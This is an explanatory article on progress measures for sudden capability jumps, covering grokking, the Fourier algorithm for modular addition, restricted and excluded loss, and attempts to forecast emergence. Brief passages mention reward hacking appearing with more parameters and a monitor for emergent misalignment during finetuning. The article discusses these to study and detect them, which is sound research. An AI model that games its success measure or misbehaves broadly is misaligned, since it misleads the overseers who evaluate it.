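# Progress measures: finding hidden progress before sudden capability jumps

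## Sudden jumps in ability and the idea of hidden progress

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while a neural network's visible performance stays flat, and so gives evidence that a sudden improvement is under way. Researchers look for such quantities because networks sometimes acquire an ability abruptly. A network may do no better than guessing for most of training, or across a wide range of model sizes, and then become good at the task with a little more training or a somewhat larger size. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reverse-engineered a small network that had learned a kind of addition and used what they found to define two progress measures.

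### Training, loss and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each input, it gives every possible answer a score, or logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how far those probabilities are from the truth. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of examples on which the right answer got the highest score. The loss can therefore change while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.1 while some wrong answer stays at 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 2.3 and accuracy remains zero.

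Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Researchers hold back other examples, the test or validation set, to check whether the network generalizes or has only memorized the training set.

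Many training recipes add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. If two solutions fit the training examples equally well, weight decay favours the one that needs less total weight. A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers find circuits and establish what they compute. Most of their work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the input, and other layers process it at each position.

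### Abilities that arrive abruptly

An emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller or less trained models and appears, often abruptly, in larger or longer-trained ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition, which is based on model scale alone, and collected dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

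A flat curve can mislead even experts. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change that the GPT-3 team had proposed.

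Tests before release measure what a model can do now, and testers naturally predict the next model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller ones. If abilities can arrive in jumps, a low score on a dangerous task is weak evidence about the next larger model. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which as little as 30% more parameters led to reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its success is measured. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the EU code for general-purpose AI, developers run lighter evaluations at set trigger points and a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The lighter evaluations would miss a jump that happened between two trigger points.

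The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily, and that current evaluations do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are, and some critics attribute the suddenness to how tests score answers.

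### Grokking

Studying jumps across model sizes takes a lot of compute, since every point on the curve is a separate model. Studying a jump within a single training run takes much less, and Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a very clear one in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries in tables for operations such as division modulo 97 (arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 97). The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

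In their main run, Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the division table. It fitted those entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. For much of the time in between, the validation loss was getting worse. By ordinary standards the network had overfitted, and few engineers would have kept training it. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on unseen ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to handle them.

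The effect depends on the amount of training data, and was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. On one task, with 25–30% of the table available for training, cutting the data by 1% raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized the training data but never generalized, even with 95% of the table.

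Weight decay was the most effective aid to generalization that Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives. But they ran the million-step example without it, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization (any device that discourages overfitting). They cite a possible explanation for the difference from Thilak and colleagues, that an instability in the optimizer can itself act as a regularizer. Weight decay is best treated as the driver of grokking in the network this account follows, but not as a requirement for grokking in general.

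Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks.

### The modular-addition network

Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P. They set P to the prime 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. They trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on all the others, so the test score has no sampling error.

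The network was a single-layer transformer. It represented each number as a list of 128 values, used four attention heads (units that each move information between positions differently), and then passed the result through 512 neurons. Training ran for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. Each step used the full training set, so one epoch was one update of the weights. From each of five random starting points, training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. At around epoch 10,000, the network generalized and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

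In a later review of his original post on the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda remarks that he half-accidentally picked a question people already cared about and studied it in an unusually interpretable model, which was small and trained on a clean algorithmic task.

### What counts as a progress measure

Nanda and colleagues require a progress measure to vary more smoothly than performance does, move before the jump, and be causally linked to the jump. The causal requirement matters most, because many quantities change smoothly during training but have nothing to do with the ability in question.

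The loss is the obvious candidate for a progress measure. It doesn't help in the modular-addition network, where the training loss drops early and stays low, and the test loss stays high until the network groks. It looks more promising in language models, since cross-entropy falls smoothly as models grow. Wei and colleagues checked six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they say this neither explains why scores such as accuracy jump nor lets anyone predict the scale at which they will.

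The problem is worse for a model's overall loss, which is averaged over all kinds of text. A single ability contributes very little to that average, so the same smooth curve could occur whether the ability appears early, late or never. A measure that explains a jump has to track what is forming inside the network for that particular task.

### Hidden progress on a search problem

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea that a network can make progress during training even when every visible score is flat. Its test case was sparse parity, in which the input is a string of n signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at a small, secret set of k positions. The network sees strings with their labels and must in effect find the secret positions.

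Suppose there are seven signs, the secret positions are 2 and 5, and the label is the product of the signs there. The string + − + + − − + has a minus at both positions, so its label is plus. Flipping the sign at position 5 would flip the label, but flipping the one at position 1 would not. The problem is hard because a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. Someone who guesses positions 2 and 3 will predict the label correctly exactly when the signs at 3 and 5 agree, which is half the time. Seven signs give only 21 pairs to try, but 50 signs with three secret positions give 19,600 triples, and the accuracy of a wrong guess doesn't show how close it is.

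Barak and colleagues nevertheless trained many kinds of network to solve this problem, from single neurons to transformers. They used strings of up to 30 signs with up to four secret positions, and found settings that worked for every kind of network. In almost all the training curves, error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell rapidly.

Several observations count against the natural explanation for the plateau, which is that gradient descent was "stumbling in the dark". If that were true, gradient descent would have no useful signal to follow, and the weights would change at random until they happened on the answer. There would then be no progress to measure before the jump.

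- **Convergence time.** A blind search over weight settings should take a time that grows exponentially with n. The observed times grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, far more slowly when k is small. This does not settle the matter, because a random search over sets of exactly k positions would scale in much the same way, though nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured such sets.
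- **No lucky early successes.** In random search the first try is as likely to succeed as any other, so some runs should finish almost at once. In a million trials none did.
- **Dependence on initialization.** When the researchers fixed the starting weights and varied only the random batches, the runs finished at similar times. The time to success depended mainly on where the network started, and little on the noise that was supposed to be doing the searching.
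- **No gain from extra width.** More neurons should mean more searches running in parallel. Very wide networks, of up to three million neurons, brought no such speed-up.

The absence of early successes seems the most damaging of these, since it tells against any memoryless search, whatever is being searched.

### The Fourier gap

Progress instead accumulates slowly, and the seven-sign example shows how it starts. A neuron whose weights all begin equal switches on when its inputs sum to zero or more, so a majority vote of the seven signs determines whether it is on. Averaged over all strings, the size of each weight's gradient is proportional to the correlation between the majority vote and the product of the label and the sign at that weight's position.

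The label is sign 2 × sign 5. At position 2, multiplying the label by sign 2 leaves sign 5, because any sign times itself is +1. At position 1, which is irrelevant, multiplying the label by sign 1 gives a product of three signs. A majority vote of seven signs has a correlation of about 0.31 with any one of them, but its correlation with a product of three of them is only about 0.06 in absolute value. The weights at positions 2 and 5 therefore get larger updates than the others from the first step. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, and Barak and colleagues call the difference between them a Fourier gap. When the label is a product of k signs, the gap is between the coefficients for products of k − 1 signs and those for products of k + 1.

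For longer strings and larger secret sets, the gap is tiny compared with the random variation in any one batch. But it pushes consistently in the same direction, so over t steps its effect grows in proportion to t, while the effect of the random variation grows only as the square root of t and is eventually smaller. The error stays flat in the meantime because it falls only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones. For an idealized network, the researchers proved that on long strings the error stays at 49% or above for almost all of the time before success. Their proof for more ordinary networks needs special starting weights and very large batches, so it covers only part of what they saw in experiments.

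If the theory is right and the relevant weights drift steadily away from their initial values, the largest change in any single weight since initialization, max |wₜ − w₀|, should rise during the plateau. It did, and faster than random movement alone would produce. In some very wide networks with an unusual type of neuron, trained on large batches, the error fell steadily from the start with no plateau, so whether the gradual process is visible in the error depends on the network.

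Barak and colleagues used the term "progress measure" more loosely than Nanda's group later did. They meant any function of the state of training that helps to predict the time remaining until success. They concede that this includes trivial examples, such as the step counter of a program working through a fixed list of candidates. The loose definition was enough to refute the idea that training is a random search. The stricter definition excludes step counters because they don't cause anything.

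The two groups also derived their measures differently. Barak and colleagues began with a task simple enough to analyse on paper, derived the mechanism that training should amplify, and used a heuristic argument from that theory to choose a quantity to track. This approach doesn't require inspecting a trained network, but it works only for tasks where the mathematics can be done, and the quantity they plotted shows only that some weight is moving steadily, not what the network is learning to compute. Nanda and colleagues had no such theory of modular addition in a transformer. They trained the network first, worked out from its weights that it adds using rotations around a circle, and then measured how much of that method was present at each point in the training run.

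## How the network adds, and the two measures built from its method

The modular-addition network places numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles, much as moving a clock's hour hand three hours past ten brings it to one. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a pattern into waves.

### The algorithm step by step

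Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and 2π is a full turn. At k = 1 the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go round the circle once, in order. At k = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. The coordinates of the point for a are cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the network computes with these coordinates:

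1. The embedding, a learned table with one row of values for each number, turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the MLP (the layer of 512 neurons) combine these into the coordinates of the sum. They use the addition formulas cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layers give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). They add up these scores over the key frequencies, the few values of k that the trained network uses.

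The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a+b−c) is a whole number of turns. Since P is prime, this happens only when c is the remainder of a + b divided by P, so the network computes the remainder without doing division.

Multiplying one input by another, as the addition formulas require, is the hard part because a network mostly adds up weighted inputs. Weighted sums are enough for the scoring, where cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights. Attention can do some multiplying, because a head scales the information it moves by a factor that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads each form products at a single frequency, while the other two only make the waves from the embedding larger.

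### Why one frequency is not enough

Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. Together they make 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4, which is the position of 1. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
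| Score at k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 1, leads by only 0.38, because 0 and 2 are next to it on the circle. With k = 2, its neighbours are 4 and 5 instead. Only 1 scores well on both circles, so adding the two scores increases its lead to 1.60.

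With 113 numbers, a single circle is much more crowded. At any frequency, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. To turn that difference into a gap of 10 between logits, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes such large weights. Combining several frequencies avoids the problem. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both, but well below zero at frequency 52.

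The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with P. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to log P will probably give the right answer a comfortable lead over the wrong ones. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically over a wide range of moduli. Single-frequency networks were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings that the researchers searched.

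### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues started by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding. The transform rewrites any list of 113 values as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies (k and 113 − k give the same wave). The embedding contained non-negligible amounts of only six frequencies, whereas an arbitrary table would contain some of all 56. The later layers made significant use of five of them, called the network's key frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

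Waves in the embedding don't prove that the network adds angles, so the researchers checked directly whether it uses the addition formulas. If it uses the cosine formula, cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) should appear in equal amounts with opposite signs. In the signal that the output layers read from the neurons at frequency 14, the amounts were 44.6 and −43.6. There are ten such signals, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. In each one, a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

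The individual neurons fit the account fairly well. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from waves of one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The network also produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all. The fit to these is more impressive, because a weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of their variance with only five coefficients to adjust.

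The best evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation to see what depended on it. Deleting everything outside the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The deletion should have hurt the network if it were also using some other method, so the deleted part was noise. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Removing the ten output directions that carry the key frequencies' sines and cosines raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 (ln 113) from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

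These tests establish what enters the neurons and what leaves them. They don't explain how the neurons turn one into the other.

### Clocks, pizzas and other algorithms

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained from four other random starting points. Each had three or four key frequencies, and the set differed every time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simpler network without attention. Many frequencies start to grow within each neuron, and the one that starts with the greatest strength and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights outgrows the others exponentially. If transformers behave the same way, the random starting weights determine which frequencies become key. Why training favours waves at all is still an open question. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*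 (2026) points out that the ability of waves to represent modular addition does not prove that training must find them.

When Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers, every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the algorithm. However, the cosine formula explained only 64% of the logit variance in one of these networks. It explained 71–74% in three networks trained with light dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches neurons off during training.

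A change to the architecture can produce a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. They fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, so it could not multiply. Their network, trained with P = 59, averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line halfway between a and b, and the neurons double its angle to get the direction of the sum. The score becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b.

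The Pizza method works poorly for pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. With P = 7, the extra factor for 3 and 6 is only 0.22 at k = 1, but it is 0.90 at k = 2, so a second circle largely makes up for the first. Zhong and colleagues found that extra circles also helped in practice. Their Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three. As they strengthened the attention, the trained networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary.

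In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons of a Pizza network double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and its contribution to the logits is a wave shifted by twice that direction's angle. Adding up these contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and the exact area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)).

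In more recent work, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They argue that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates. In the worked example, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Only 1, the right answer, is in both groups.

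In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found that, even with ordinary attention, the signals reaching the neurons formed the filled disc that averaging produces. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally in practice. If this is also true of Nanda's network, its neurons do more of the multiplying, and its attention heads less, than the original account suggests. However, the training conditions were quite different, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs with very weak weight decay, while Nanda's group used 30% and strong weight decay.

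The circle is less universal than some summaries suggest. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34.31% passed a strict test for circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including Zhong's.

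However, the Clock also appears outside modular addition. In the review of his original post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that his techniques were very specific to this task, though he hoped they would be relevant to how language models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and add them with the Clock algorithm.

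### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into progress measures by applying them to the network throughout training. Both measures start from the logits, which form a 113 × 113 grid for each candidate answer, with one value for each pair of inputs a and b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a combination of 12,769 wave patterns in a and b.

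Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its output. The calculation keeps the constant term and 20 others, sets the rest to zero, and measures the resulting loss. The 20 terms are the four products cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) at each of the five key frequencies, which combine to give cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). A fall in restricted loss indicates progress because it means the addition circuit would give better answers if nothing else in the output interfered. The choice between training and test examples matters little. Nanda's original post used a forerunner called trig loss, and its values on the two sets were almost identical.

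Excluded loss uses the opposite ablation. It removes the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms at the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and measures the loss on only the training examples. A rise in excluded loss indicates progress, because it means the network's good performance on those examples has come to depend on the addition circuit. Ordinary training loss doesn't show this change because it drops early and stays low. Measuring excluded loss on the test examples wouldn't show it either, because a network that has only memorized the training examples fails on the test examples whether or not those terms are removed.

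Excluded loss is informative only if memorization survives the deletion, and there is good reason to expect that it does. Removing one frequency takes away 2 of the 12,769 directions in which the logits can vary, and removing all five takes away 10. Nothing makes a memorized table of answers follow waves in a + b, so we assume its contribution is spread thinly over all the directions. The deletion should then remove almost none of that contribution, but all of the addition circuit's. If so, excluded loss will stay close to the training loss for as long as the network is only memorizing.

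Both definitions use the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also describe a version of excluded loss that doesn't need the key frequencies. It deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss. They report that the curves are broadly similar. This version still assumes that the network adds with waves.

The dispute over Clocks and Pizzas has a limited effect on the measures because both use only the logits, and a Pizza network's logits also contain waves in a + b at a few frequencies. Those logits include an extra factor, which is never negative and averages about 0.64, so it weakens the waves without cancelling them. Networks with non-circular embeddings might need different measures.

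### Sparsity and total weight

Nanda and colleagues tracked two further quantities that don't require knowing the key frequencies. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. They applied it to the strengths of the waves in the embedding and in the map from neurons to logits. If 10 of 113 waves shared all the strength equally, the coefficient would be 0.91. A rise means the network is concentrating on fewer frequencies.

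The other measure is the sum of the squares of all the weights, which weight decay pushes down. If it falls while the training loss stays near zero, the network is fitting the same examples with smaller weights, possibly because it has switched to a method that needs less weight. But the sum can also fall when the method hasn't changed. Scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor doesn't change their combined effect, and the sum is smallest when the two layers are equally large. Nanda saw the layers even out soon after memorization, so a fall in the sum is weak evidence of a new circuit unless the more specific measures change too.

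## What the measures show during training, and whether they give advance warning

Nanda and colleagues found that restricted and excluded loss both changed steadily during the long stretch of training when the test score stayed flat. They divide training into three phases: memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Test performance jumps only during cleanup.

### The three phases

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
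|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

The network first memorizes its training pairs. During this phase, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting those pairs without the waves it will later use to add. Around epoch 1,400, excluded loss starts to rise, a sign that the network has begun to rely on the addition circuit. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation, then drops sharply during cleanup.

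Four other networks, which differed from the first only in their random seed, went through the same phases. All five had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each.

### Why test performance jumps last

During circuit formation, the network contains both memorized answers and an addition circuit, and each logit is the sum of their contributions. Both favour the right answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs the memorized part doesn't help and still changes the logits, which interferes with the addition circuit.

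A made-up example shows how accuracy can rise abruptly even when the circuit's contribution doesn't change. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 5 over each of the 112 wrong ones, and the memorized part adds a random amount to every score, with a standard deviation of 4. The largest random gain among the wrong answers is then about 10, and the right answer scores highest only about one time in ten. If the standard deviation shrinks to 2 while the lead stays at 5, the right answer wins about half the time. At 1, it wins about 99% of the time.

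Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing the interference, leaving only the key frequencies in the output. With this change, accuracy improved earlier in training than the full network's accuracy did, so the network had learned to add before it removed the interference. In the real network, though, restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so part of the late improvement probably comes from the circuit itself getting stronger.

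### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation, with evidence they call suggestive, for why a network keeps changing after it fits its training data. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent always pushes towards larger logits, which require larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. These two effects eventually balance. If another method can reach the same training loss with smaller weights, the network can move towards it gradually without performing worse on the training data along the way.

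Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed the same idea in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from little weight. A memorizing circuit gets less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example takes more weight to store, whereas a circuit that adds needs about the same weight however many examples there are. At some training set size, the two are equally efficient. The theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported. Experiments confirmed both, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized loses that ability when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops at partial test accuracy. I think these confirmed predictions are better evidence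 for the theory than its fit to existing curves.

Results for other moduli in Nanda's experiments support the same conclusion. With P = 53, 30% of the pairs is only about 840 examples, which are easy to memorize, and the networks never generalized at the usual weight decay of 1 but did at 5. With P = 401, the same share is about 48,000 examples, and the networks generalized immediately under every weight decay tried. In the standard network without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the addition circuit never formed.

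Weight decay is only one factor. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that the choice of training examples limits how high test accuracy can go. In modular addition, a network can generalize to an unseen pair only if suitable training pairs are near it, so a badly spread training set can keep accuracy below 100% however long the network trains.

### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

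All this explains the jump only after it has happened. A researcher watching the network at epoch 5,000 would see low test accuracy and wouldn't yet know the key frequencies. If she knew that the network would use waves to do addition, she could use the version of excluded loss that tries every frequency to see that a circuit was forming. But she couldn't tell whether the jump was 1,000 or 10,000 epochs away, because no known value of excluded loss marks the point at which it happens. The boundary at epoch 9,400 comes from looking at the completed curves.

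Nanda and colleagues write that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when a sudden jump will happen, and they leave developing one to future work.

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that early-warning signals need testing on outcomes nobody has seen yet before anyone relies on them. In nearly all the studies that link internal changes to later changes in behaviour, researchers first analysed the completed mechanism and then traced it backwards through saved copies of the network.

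A signal that precedes every jump is of little use if it also appears in networks that never jump, and researchers can't detect such false alarms by studying only successful runs. Excluded loss correctly stayed low in the run without weight decay, which never jumped, but that is a single case.

### How much warning there is

In the modular-addition network, excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss suddenly drops. Not every network that groks shows this gap. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to a simpler task, which is to determine whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). The correct answers form a checkerboard over the grid of all possible pairs, so they could measure how much of that pattern was in the network's output without referring to a fully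 trained network.

In the four runs the researchers examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Two measures in the style of Barak and colleagues did no better. The distance the weights had moved from their starting point levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern inside the last hidden layer appeared only around the time of the jump. The researchers had the exact rule, so the lack of early warning is hard to blame on not knowing what to look for.

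Lin and Wang did find an earlier change, in how the network responds to weight decay. They restarted training from saved points along the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, and recorded how much sooner or later each copy generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect. Later, larger increases brought generalization forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the unmodified network reached 90% test accuracy. It gives no usable warning, though, because each measurement requires training a copy until it generalizes, and by then the researcher has already seen the jump. The runs were also unusually clean. Only 105 of 1,000 met the researchers' criteria for a long plateau with a sharp rise and high final accuracy, and they studied 30 of those.

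*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment rather than grokking. In emergent misalignment, further training on narrow data makes a language model misbehave more broadly. Among the 24 runs in which both the alarm and the misbehaviour crossed a 6% threshold, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in 4, at the same check in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero steps, so the monitor usually detected the change without forecasting it.

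### Measures that need no knowledge of the task

Several groups have looked for quantities that would work on any classification task, usually by examining how the network arranges its examples internally.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use a measure called the critical dimension. They take the representations that feed the network's last layer and project them at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the classes at least half the time, so a low value means the classes are easy to separate. On modular addition, sparse parity and a task about combining permutations, it fell gradually, and between 5% and 50% of its total fall on test examples came before grokking began. This is good evidence of hidden progress, but at the low end of that range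 the signal is weak. Chou and colleagues call their measures diagnostic and don't offer them as forecasts.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) reports how long before grokking its measure gives a warning. The measure, also called ILDR, is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes divided by the average squared spread within a class, calculated on held-out examples. Golwala counted a warning when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the warning came an average of 950 steps before grokking, with a standard deviation of 250 steps.

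I think that number flatters the method. Golwala dates grokking from the moment accuracy passes 95%, by which time anyone watching the ordinary test score would have noticed the improvement. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag was already above 30% in four, and it ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%. Golwala accordingly says that the flag doesn't predict how long full generalization will take. The lead also vanished with more training data. With half of all pairs available for training, the flag and the jump came at the same step, and with 40% the flag came 500 steps late. (These were single runs.)

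### Counting false alarms

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made the most direct attempt to turn warning signs into forecasts. Howe argues that nobody had scored earlier work properly. In Howe's view, a forecaster should state in advance when an ability will emerge, give a range around that time, and also be tested on runs in which the ability never emerges.

Howe first applied this standard to 466 grokking runs, with mixed results. On networks that recognize handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, without false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Some of those networks built the right internal structure but never generalized, and they showed stronger signs of progress than the successful networks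 did before their jumps. This is a serious problem for using progress measures as alarms, because Nanda's group designed the measures for this type of task.

A task-independent measure also did badly. It initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms on new runs, and it turned out to respond mostly to changes Howe had made to the training.

### Induction heads and their precursor

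Howe had more success with induction heads in small language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria", the head makes "Lopez" a likely next word.

The induction head depends on an earlier head, called a previous-token head (a token is a word or piece of a word). The previous-token head marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of "Lopez" carries the information "preceded by Maria". When the model reaches the second "Maria", the induction head finds the position with that mark and predicts "Lopez". Because the induction head uses the earlier head's output, the circuit normally needs two layers.

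Induction heads form abruptly. Barez and colleagues recount that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' use of earlier context improved sharply at the same time. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the change is sudden because the two attention heads involved depend on each other. While both are rough, improving either one barely reduces the loss. As one gets better, the other becomes more useful, so progress speeds up.

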